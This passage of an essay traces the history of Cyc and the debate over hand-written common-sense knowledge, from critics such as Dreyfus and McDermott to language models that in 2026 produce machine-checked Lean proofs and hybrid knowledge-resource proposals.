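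OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, attracted few users, and a version that Cycorp released in 2008 for linking data across the web has no known applications. OpenCyc gave users a large system of categories but left out most of what was supposed to make Cyc special, so it wasn't a fair test of whether people wanted hand-written common sense. Users had to take on trust that the full version could do something interesting with the categories.

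Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) argue that Cyc's closed approach held the field back. Their paper, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, summarises a workshop of more than 50 people. They write that legal restrictions on Cyc made it hard for an open-source community to form, and that OpenCyc gave access to only a small fraction of the knowledge base. They want engineers to be able to add a module of knowledge to a program as easily as they now install a software library. Several of them had spent much of their careers on written knowledge, and at least two had worked at Cycorp, so they know the problems well but have reason to hope that the idea has a future.

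### How far an open Cyc might have gone

SAT research shows what an open Cyc could have looked like. Its researchers agreed on a standard format for problems in 1993, and since 2002 they have held regular competitions in which all solvers are run on the same problems and hardware. Developers build on each other's published code. The 2022 winner was a modified version of the 2021 winner, which was a modified version of the 2020 winner. But some developers of early solvers kept their code private, and the source code for siege, one of the best solvers of 2003, now seems to be lost.

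Cycorp could have published a few thousand common-sense questions each year and let anyone compete to answer them with the same knowledge base. Suppose this had improved Cyc's inference as much as two decades of work improved SAT solvers, which was about as much as two decades of better hardware improved them. If hardware improved a thousandfold in that time, Cyc could have searched three steps deeper with ten choices per step, or ten steps deeper if researchers had also cut the choices to two. It might then have answered many of the questions that timed out.

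Volunteers could also have found gaps faster than Cycorp's staff. Thousands of people asking Cyc questions would have noticed the missing assertions about bread, the sky and starvation that Pratt found in one session. An open project with $1 billion might plausibly have reached 100 million assertions and covered everyday life far better than Cyc did.

Still, general rules are hard to write even when a project is open to volunteers. Volunteers on other projects mostly contributed simple facts. Chaudhri and colleagues credit some of the best past work on basic topics such as time and space to a few exceptionally gifted people, and they want a repeatable method that ordinary contributors can follow. Nobody had such a method in 2001. Wikipedia succeeded partly because its volunteers could write in their own language, while CycL took training to use.

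On a favourable guess, an open and well-funded Cyc would have become a widely used reference work for other programs. It would have answered many more everyday questions and might have made new expert systems several times cheaper to build. It would still have fallen well short of general intelligence, because people would have had to supply the knowledge for each new field until somebody found a way for the program to read. With the extra money, researchers would probably have answered Lenat's question sooner. Public tests every year could have shown them by about 2005 whether Cyc was learning faster as it grew.

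## Whether written-out knowledge could ever have been enough

Even an open and well-funded Cyc would have depended on people to write its knowledge. If that weakness came from Cyc's particular methods, more research might have fixed it. But critics had argued since the 1960s that nobody could produce general intelligence by writing statements, however many they wrote.

### The argument in favour

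The case for Cyc begins with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) defines such a system as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, change and delete those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means the system can use it to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out.

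Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that people can organise any large enough system of this kind to be generally intelligent. Cyc needed only the second claim to be true. Newell and Simon presented both claims as scientific hypotheses that could be false, and compared them to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors learned what kind of cause to look for.

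The hypothesis is a stronger or weaker claim depending on what counts as a symbol. Cyc's symbols stood for things that people have words for, such as birds or grief. If the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory also count, a neural network running on a computer is a symbol system too. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* cites David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who pointed out that on this reading the hypothesis means little more than that a computer can be intelligent. Newell and Simon's hypothesis could therefore be true even if Cyc could never have reached general intelligence.

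Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 paper supplied the rest of the argument:

1. People handle familiar problems with specific knowledge, and unexpected ones with general knowledge and distant analogies (the Breadth Hypothesis).
2. People can write most of this knowledge down explicitly.
3. The amount is limited. They expected the writing to take about 200 person-years.
4. Known methods of reasoning are good enough to use it.
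5. A program can't learn it from scratch, so people have to write it.

If symbols are sufficient and the first four premises are true, a hand-written knowledge base would have been enough. The claim about learning from scratch only explains why people had to write it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum supported the Breadth Hypothesis with examples from engineering. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit first draws on general knowledge of electronics, then on experience with the same company's other products. After that, the engineer might think of the current as water and look for leaks, or smack the device. In another example, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. People realise at once that the machine is still fine for large parts but that small ones might fall through. An expert system for scheduling the factory's work can't adapt in this way, because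 its builders included only the details that scheduling normally needs.

These examples are convincing about what people can do, but they don't show that people do it with anything like written statements. Most of the critics attacked the assumption that they do. In *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, Kirsh listed this among the field's basic disputed assumptions, along with the idea that researchers can study thinking without giving the thinker a body.

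### Dreyfus on background understanding

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that much of what people understand is skill. A beginner learning to drive follows rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about rules. On this view, the rules are a teaching aid, and writing down more of them would not produce the skill.

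Dreyfus (1998) also used a children's story that AI researchers had studied. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, but a friend warns her that Jack already has one and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old understands that "it" means the new kite. A programmer could add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions, since somebody may already have too many marbles.

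According to this objection, the project is impossible because people can apply a rule only by relying on an understanding that is not itself a set of rules. If that understanding consisted of rules, people would need further rules to apply them, and so on forever.

The endless regress is the weaker part of the argument, because every inference engine has a built-in procedure for applying rules and doesn't need another rule for that. Many of the exceptions could also be removed by a single rule about how people use things, much as one category covered melted statues, bells and keys. Someone who can fly only one kite at a time has little use for a second, but people use up cookies and money, so more of them is useful.

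Dreyfus made a stronger point when he asked where such a rule belongs. It isn't really about birthday parties, household objects or gifts, so a program that searches under those headings won't find it. Cyc had this problem with its microtheories, and its inference engine had it whenever thousands of irrelevant rules matched a question.

Lenat and Feigenbaum answered the objection about skill by proposing to describe seeing, moving and feeling in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people who do these things, without giving Cyc the abilities themselves. A program that can't ride a bicycle can still work out that someone with a broken arm shouldn't ride one. This is a fair answer for many questions, but it doesn't help if noticing what is relevant is itself a skill.

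Dreyfus's argument also has a technical limit. A logic program can carry out any computation, so a programmer could in principle rewrite a neural network as logical statements, most of them about multiplying and adding numbers. If a network on an ordinary computer can have common sense, some set of statements can too. But nobody could have thought of those statements. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contains 175 billion numbers. Typing one per second would take more than 5,500 years, and the typist could not work out which numbers to type.

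### Smith on meaning and situation

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He thought they had jumped from broad intuitions about intelligence to a plan for building it, without working out what it means for a machine to represent anything. In particular, he thought they treated a statement's meaning as contained entirely in the statement. Smith held that meaning also depends on who uses the statement, in what situation and for what purpose.

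For example, "the road is clear" can mean that there is no traffic or that somebody has removed the snow. A driver and a snowplough crew would each know immediately which was meant because of what they were doing, but an encyclopedia isn't engaged in any task that could settle the meaning. Cyc had the same problem with "last August", which refers to a different month depending on when it is said, so somebody had to turn it into a date before entering it.

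Cyc's microtheories partly addressed the problem of context by letting authors state the context in which an assertion holds. This works when an author can describe the context in advance, but a person or program still has to recognise which context applies, and even trained ontologists could need several minutes to choose one. Smith argued that an electronic encyclopedia could not be enough by itself, but he left open whether a computer that took part in the world could be intelligent.

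Thirty years later, Brachman and Levesque, who had spent their careers on symbolic AI, reached a similar view. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) defines common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary goals. It compares existing systems to calculators for facts, because a user chooses the question, supplies the relevant situation and presses a button, and the program does not use the answer itself. People mostly follow routines and turn to common sense when something unexpected happens, so a system also needs some way to detect the unexpected, pick out the relevant knowledge and decide when to give up.

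Brachman and Levesque still expected the knowledge in Cyc to be useful. They described a missing part that they thought researchers could build. Lenat and Feigenbaum had assumed that no such part was missing when they claimed that known reasoning methods were good enough.

### Brooks and the body

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took the opposite approach and built robots with no central model of the world. One layer of control kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and the robot looked at the world again whenever it needed information. Insects impressed Brooks. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of this work, quotes the remark that an insect can fly and navigate with only a hundred thousand neurons, so it can't be doing complicated symbolic mathematics.

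Brooks thought human intelligence was too complex and too poorly understood "at the moment" for researchers to divide it into the right parts. If he was right, Cyc was premature but not necessarily impossible.

The obvious reply is that flying around a room is weak evidence about how people work out why Wellington was sad. Oren Etzioni also argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research. A program can also act in a real software environment, such as an operating system or a database, where experiments are much cheaper.

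Gunning described a version of the objection that applies more directly to Cyc. Psychologists and neuroscientists have found considerable evidence that people store concepts partly as traces of seeing and moving. When you think of a door, the neurons that would move your arm to open it become slightly active. If someone asks you whether an elephant can fit through a doorway, you probably imagine it trying.

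Cyc could answer the elephant question by comparing two sizes. A sofa is harder because it may fit only if someone tips it on end and turns it halfway through. A person can imagine this in seconds, but describing every useful rotation in logic would be very tedious. A program that simulates shapes would handle it better. Cyc could have called such a program as another reasoning module, so the sofa example is an argument against relying on statements alone.

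### McDermott on deduction

Drew McDermott's criticism was harder for symbolic AI researchers to dismiss because he had worked in the field for years and had helped devise the Yale shooting problem. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), he attacked the plan of writing down what people know in logic and deciding later how programs should use it. The plan would make sense if most thinking were deduction, since deduction depends only on what the statements mean, but McDermott had decided that "very few interesting inferences are deductions".

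Suppose you find an empty soda cup on your desk and conclude that somebody drank the soda. This doesn't follow logically, because somebody might have poured the soda down the sink. You chose the most plausible explanation, and logic alone doesn't provide a way to rank explanations.

In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), John McCarthy accepts that this inference needs something besides deduction, but maintains that deduction is still essential. His group had already found two new ways to solve the shooting problem. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a note from McCarthy's files, makes the better point that what matters is which inferences a program can usefully carry out by deduction, however people do them. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and geometers later proved it. The note also concedes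 that turning each new area of life into deductive mathematics had taken many years.

Other commentators mostly took McDermott's side. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had not gone far enough in describing the problems with logic. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, pointed out that nearly all the conclusions a program could draw are a waste of time, and that which ones are worth drawing depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. But Doyle still wanted researchers to write down knowledge before programming, as long as they included preferences and plans as well as facts.

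McDermott's objection is about practicality. He had not proved that logic could never work, and years later he only half-agreed with a writer who called deduction hopeless for realistic applications (McDermott 2003). Cyc's history supports his objection quite well, since its engineers added defaults, arguments for and against a conclusion, and over a thousand specialized modules, and then switched off the general prover.

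McCarthy had told the critics that the only real way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise", but nobody had one in 1986.

### Could a program learn common sense from scratch?

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a learning program could not be that method because a program that starts with little knowledge is slow to gain more, a problem they called a Catch-22. They compared AM and EURISKO, which had both run out of discoveries, to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They also listed other researchers' wishes, including "If only our neural net were big enough," and wrote that the world isn't like that.

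Babies are an obvious counterexample, since they learn without being given a million written statements. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that evolution has prepared babies' brains to learn useful things. Later research partly supports this. According to Gunning, very young children expect objects to hold together, to move along continuous paths, and to move only when something touches them. This short list of principles suggests that a learner needs a good starting structure, but it gives little reason to think a learner needs a large store of facts about things like weddings and supermarkets.

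Language models are a much better test because they start training with random numbers and no hand-written common sense. Lenat was right that writers leave out the obvious, but what they write still depends on it. Although hardly anyone states that dead people stay dead, a character who dies in one chapter of a story rarely appears alive in the next, so a network that predicts otherwise will usually be wrong.

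Language models show that Lenat was wrong to claim that a program couldn't make good use of text until people had given it most of common sense by hand. They don't show that a program could learn common sense from scratch, because people wrote all the text they learned from.

He was closer to being right about speed, because starting with almost nothing does make learning very inefficient. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by about age 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on some 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), around 100,000 times as much. Lenat and Feigenbaum did not foresee that computers would become fast enough, and text plentiful enough, for the inefficiency not to matter.

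### Winograd schemas

To show that reading requires common sense, Lenat liked to use sentences in which readers need knowledge of the world to tell what a pronoun refers to. The pair about police, demonstrators and violence is a version of a 1972 example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave another: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" is the dog, but if the second sentence is "She smashed it", "it" is the window.

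A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema. Changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to but leaves the grammar the same. Lenat liked such examples because a person who knows about dogs and windows doesn't notice the difficulty. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with a collection of them, partly because they are hard to solve by looking up which words often occur together.

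For a while the test looked very hard. At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58 percent of a set of similar pronoun problems right, when guessing would have given about 45 percent. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model called RoBERTa further on a large new set of such problems, and it got about 90 percent on Levesque's original collection, a little below what people score. It did this without hand-written rules about the things in the problems, such as dogs or windows.

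This doesn't prove that the model understood the sentences as people do. It might have learned quirks in how people write such problems, and some of the original problems had been on the web for years. But Lenat used these sentences to argue that a program would be stuck without hand-written common sense, and by 2019 a program without it clearly wasn't stuck.

RoBERTa had no body and learned only from text written by people with bodies, so at least for pronoun problems like these, a system doesn't need a body of its own.

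Language models fit McDermott's view better than Brooks's. They don't work by deduction from stored statements, and they are the different method McCarthy had asked for. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 25 models alongside people on everyday knowledge and describes ordinary reasoning in both as pattern matching.

### What is left of the Knowledge Principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that breadth matters. The first programs to show much common sense had absorbed a huge amount of knowledge about nearly everything, and no one found a short theory of thought that could replace that knowledge.

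Specific knowledge seems to matter as well. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports how language models did on French trivia questions at three levels of difficulty. On the topics that suited them best, the models beat a group of five French speakers. On the topics that suited them worst, the models stayed close to chance even on the beginners' questions, while the people scored higher and did gradually worse as the questions got harder. General ability didn't make up for missing facts, which is what the Knowledge Principle predicts.

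It also looks like the brittleness Lenat and Feigenbaum described in 1987, when they wrote that expert systems fail abruptly at the edge of their knowledge, while people get worse more gradually. The comparison is small, though, and the researchers picked the hard topics because models did badly on them, so the low scores there are partly a result of that selection.

Explicit knowledge turned out not to be necessary for common sense. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that an intelligent system needs to store much of its knowledge as separate, readable pieces, so that it can check, repair and generalise from them. A language model keeps its knowledge spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read like a list of rules. Explicit knowledge is still useful because readable statements are easier to correct. Anyone at Cycorp could have added to Cyc the fact that bread is not a drink by typing one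 line, while a language model has no single number that could be changed to make the same correction.

Language models show that people did not have to write common sense by hand, but their success does not prove that hand-written knowledge could not have worked. Airships crossed the Atlantic for years before aeroplanes replaced them on that route. Whether hand-written knowledge would have been enough has to be judged on the other premises.

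The case for written-out knowledge looks weak on two points. Cyc's known reasoning methods could not reliably find the relevant rule among millions, and its developers never showed that people can write down most of what they know as statements. A better system might still overcome both problems. The most direct evidence would be a human-readable knowledge base that, without a neural network, answers everyday questions about as well as a language model does, but nobody has published one.

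## What happens when learned models supply the formal knowledge

A neural network could still help write such a knowledge base, even if the finished product ran without one. Lenat's plan stalled because Cyc could not read well enough, and language models can read. If a model turned text into logical statements and an inference engine reasoned with them, the system might learn from text as Lenat had planned.

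### Lenat and Marcus's proposal

Lenat and Marcus proposed joining the two kinds of system in July 2023, a month before Lenat died. They thought that the language models of the time produced plausible text that nobody could rely on, partly because the models invented sources. Cyc could list the rules and sources behind every conclusion, but it knew too little and was much worse at English. Each would therefore do what the other did badly:

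- The model would translate English into CycL and make Cyc's stilted English more natural.
- Cyc would look for arguments for and against the model's answers.
- Cyc would draw further conclusions from a conversation and pass them to the model.
- Cyc would generate millions or billions of common-sense statements as training text, such as that people believe cats can breathe.

The translation from English matters most here, because it is what the knowledge pump lacked. Lenat and Marcus suggested working through the model's training text a sentence at a time:

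1. The model translates a sentence into rough CycL.
2. Cyc repairs the result, as automatically as possible, and finds the right context for it.
3. Cyc tries to prove the statement from what it already has. If it can, the statement is redundant.
4. Cyc tries to disprove it. If it can, either the statement or the context is probably wrong.
5. Cyc checks whether a stronger version of an existing assertion would cover the new one.

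They also proposed a way to train the translator. Cyc could already turn CycL into English, so it could translate one of its own assertions, have the model translate the English back, and correct the model against the original. Cyc's 30 million assertions would supply 30 million training examples with almost no new labour. But these would all be in Cyc's own stiff English, on subjects it already covered, so a model could do well on them and still translate newspaper articles poorly.

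In an early trial, GPT-3 translated into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular day in 2022. The result looked enough like real CycL to briefly amaze Cyc's team, but it had the date touching the object, left out "you", and gave several relations the wrong name or the wrong number of arguments. Cyc could catch the first mistake, since dates can't touch things. The missing "you" is harder to catch because the statement can still make sense without it.

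Steps 3 and 4 also needed the inference engine, which often ran out of time, and most false statements contradict nothing in Cyc anyway. Cycorp doesn't seem to have published a test of the whole loop.

### How a computer checks a translated proof

Mathematicians have tried the same division of labour with a much better checker. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Take the fact that two even numbers add up to an even number. On paper, the proof is one line: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). In Lean it looks like this:

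```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem. The next two give names to m and n, and the last gives m + n as the number k and calls a standard procedure, "omega", to do the arithmetic. If a language model had written m * n there by mistake, Lean would have had to show that 2m + 2n equals 2mn. It can't, so it would have rejected the proof with an error message, which the model could have used to try again.

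For a long proof, a model can first write the main theorem and a plan of smaller ones, marking each missing proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts temporarily. The model then fills the gaps one at a time, repairing whatever Lean rejects and adding any definitions missing from the library. The proof is finished when no placeholder remains.

The kernel leaves some things unchecked. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the Italian company noze, warns about leftover placeholders and extra axioms, which are statements that a file assumes without proof. Another command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so both are easy to find. It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means the same thing as its title. Suppose a translator reverses a condition and writes "every number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime". Lean will accept a proof of this because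 there are no such numbers, so someone has to read the statement to catch the mistake.

### Accuracy in 2025

In 2025, researchers at the Chinese company StepFun reported training a model to translate mathematical problems into Lean statements. A program could prove that the model's first attempt was equivalent to the reference translation for 40.5 percent of the problems in one collection and 26.7 percent in another. These figures may understate the model's accuracy, because the program could fail to prove equivalence for some good translations.

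Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon built a system for company policies, which are closer to everyday language. It translated a policy into logic and then checked whether a statement, such as a chatbot's answer to a customer, followed from it. To catch mistranslations, it could translate the statement several times and compare the versions. They reported soundness above 99 percent, which means the system very rarely approved a statement that didn't follow.

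StepFun's figures measure how often a translation was right, while Amazon's measures how rarely the system accepted a wrong answer. A system can do very well on Amazon's measure by refusing to answer whenever its translations disagree, which is fine for a bank's chatbot. A knowledge pump would need to do well on both measures, because it has to add most of what it reads to the knowledge base.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

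By 2026, models could translate entire proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and relied on many earlier results. In *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Bailey (2026) recalls that Wiles needed a former student's help to fix an error in an earlier version.

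In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a human effort to do the same since 2024. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that his project follows a modern proof, while Claude followed a 1995 account of the original argument. Claude still had to build several areas of advanced mathematics in Lean to finish.

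Claude had a written proof to follow in that case. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that nobody had been able to prove. It came as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users certified it as correct. They had checked four things:

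1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had reported this.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

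Two of those checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 definitions and theorems, and on only Lean's three standard axioms. If each of those definitions and theorems had a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be about one in three million. No human referee could read that much, and a language model checking its own work would make mistakes. This is the best evidence so far that formal logic can do something that learned models can't do reliably alone.

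However, the proof is explicit but not easy to understand. Two days after its release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide still left thirteen steps without a proof in ordinary mathematical language. Symbolic AI's supporters have always valued knowledge that people can read, but at this scale people can read it only in the sense that they could look up any particular line.

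### Proofs about software

Claude has done similar work on ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company and its partner Theorem proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs use. Such work had usually taken experts years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of odd inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026).

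Each OSS-Fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library. Anthropic's researchers automatically turned these tests into formal statements that the program won't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, and Claude then tried to prove them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. One bug in libexpat, a library for reading a common file format, let certain inputs overrun the memory set aside for them.

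Nobody had to interview the libraries' developers to get these statements, because a memory crash is a fault in any program. Stating everything a program should do is much harder. A programmer who wants to verify a payroll system first has to write down what counts as correct pay. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications. Their company sells verification services, so they have some interest in saying so, but they are right, and the problem is a smaller form of the old knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

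### Comparison with hand entry

| Work | Written by | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, to 2022 | People | 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years |
| Four-colour theorem, 2005 | People | About 60,000 lines | No figure |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | Claude | 13 million lines | 11 days |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Claude, with Alpöge | 17 million lines | No figure |
| 123 software libraries, 2026 | Claude | About 180 million lines | No figure |

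*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the figure for the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem was a landmark in its day. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, points out that several later projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details.

The number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of the knowledge in it, and lines of proof aren't equivalent to assertions. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and the shorter version still passed every check. Lenat had made a similar point about counting assertions.

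The 29,500 intermediate theorems in the Fermat proof are a better unit of comparison. At Lenat's rate of 80 minutes per new general rule, one person would need about 20 years to write that many statements, and most of these theorems are much harder to get right than a rule about weddings. Even if this comparison is off by a factor of ten, how fast people can write no longer limits how much formal mathematics can be produced.

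### Which part does the general work

A supporter of symbolic AI can argue that logic was the right approach all along and lacked only a system that could read. Lean's theorems are explicit statements in an expressive language, much as Lenat wanted. People wrote Mathlib by hand over many years, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how each new result builds on earlier ones and makes later work faster, as Lenat had hoped would happen with Cyc. Alpöge's proof used Mathlib directly, including its statement of the hypothesis, so the most impressive result depends on a hand-written knowledge base.

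On the other reading, the learned model does the general reasoning, and logic now only checks it. Programs that check proofs have existed for decades, and none of them came close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The model is the new component. Claude supplies the next step and Lean's kernel checks it, whereas Cyc relied on its general prover to find the next step, and the prover failed at that.

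The same kind of model can also move between fields without new rules. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a program for compressing files, into Lean and then proved it correct (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). The AI had no special training in theorem proving, and nobody wrote it a knowledge base about compression.

The second reading is more convincing, because the ability to handle a new problem comes mainly from the model. Claude could still suggest proofs without Lean, though people would take much longer to find its mistakes and might never trust the longest proofs. If Claude were removed instead, Lean would only check what people typed. Lean's error messages do guide the model while it works, so Lean contributes more than a final check.

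Lenat and Marcus were still right that a model's own explanations are a poor substitute for a proof. Krause and Stolzenburg (2024), in *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning*, argued that common-sense reasoning doesn't need formal structures, and the language models they tested did well without any. But when GPT-3.5, an older model, answered medical questions, it always gave a detailed and plausible explanation, even though 40 percent of its answers were wrong. Newer models have far more medical knowledge, but a reader still can't tell from a fluent explanation whether the answer is right.

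Marcus has continued to argue for hybrids. In July 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated the idea, because they did better when they could run ordinary computer code. The 2026 proofs are stronger evidence for hybrids, but they offer little support for the other half of the 2023 proposal, because Claude didn't need Cyc's common-sense knowledge.

### Everyday knowledge has no checker

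Mathematics suits this method unusually well because its terms have exact definitions. Everything in the Riemann proof follows from three axioms, so a mistaken theorem can't go unnoticed. A knowledge base about everyday life is nearly all axioms. In Cyc, for example, somebody asserted "People love their children" without deriving it from anything more basic. If a model added a million such statements, a program could check that they were grammatical and didn't contradict each other, but not that they were true.

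The meanings of words are also less settled. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol". If a model used one relation for both, a program could infer that someone can pour the alcohol out of the wine, just as they can pour the wine out of the bottle. Each statement looks fine by itself, so the mistake shows up only when someone asks a question that depends on the difference between the two meanings of "contains".

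Tax rules and company policies have written definitions, and an official can settle disputes about what they mean. Models can probably take over much of the knowledge engineering for these subjects, which would have greatly helped the expert-systems industry. It is less clear how they could do it for a rule like "people take off their shoes indoors", which has no official text. A second model could review the rule, but it may have learned the same mistakes as the first from the same kind of text.

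### The 2025 plan for a shared knowledge resource

For this reason, Chaudhri and colleagues want people to stay involved. They propose a new public store of knowledge that people can inspect, with a permissive licence and a nonprofit foundation to run it. It would work somewhat like Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Each module would serve a particular task, and users could try it online without installing anything.

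Language models could write out what they have learned about a subject, interview experts, and translate documents into logic. People would define what the knowledge is for and review the results. If a reviewer needed one minute per statement, 100 million statements would take about 830 person-years, well under half the labour that went into Cyc. That is feasible, but finding missing exceptions was always the slow part, and one minute is probably only enough to spot obvious errors.

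The proposal also sensibly addresses Cyc's lack of public tests. Experts who know how a system works would question it for a few hours, as Pratt did with Cyc, and test the steps of its reasoning as well as its answers. Chaudhri and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.8 percent of AI researchers and others in the field thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Most of the respondents gave that answer before a language model had proved anything like the Riemann hypothesis, and some might now choose a lower number.

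Chaudhri and colleagues suggest language models as the first users of the new resource, which would give them trusted facts to check their answers against. Lenat had planned for a hand-built knowledge base to become intelligent by learning to read. Chaudhri's group would instead start with a program that can already read and give it a knowledge base to consult.
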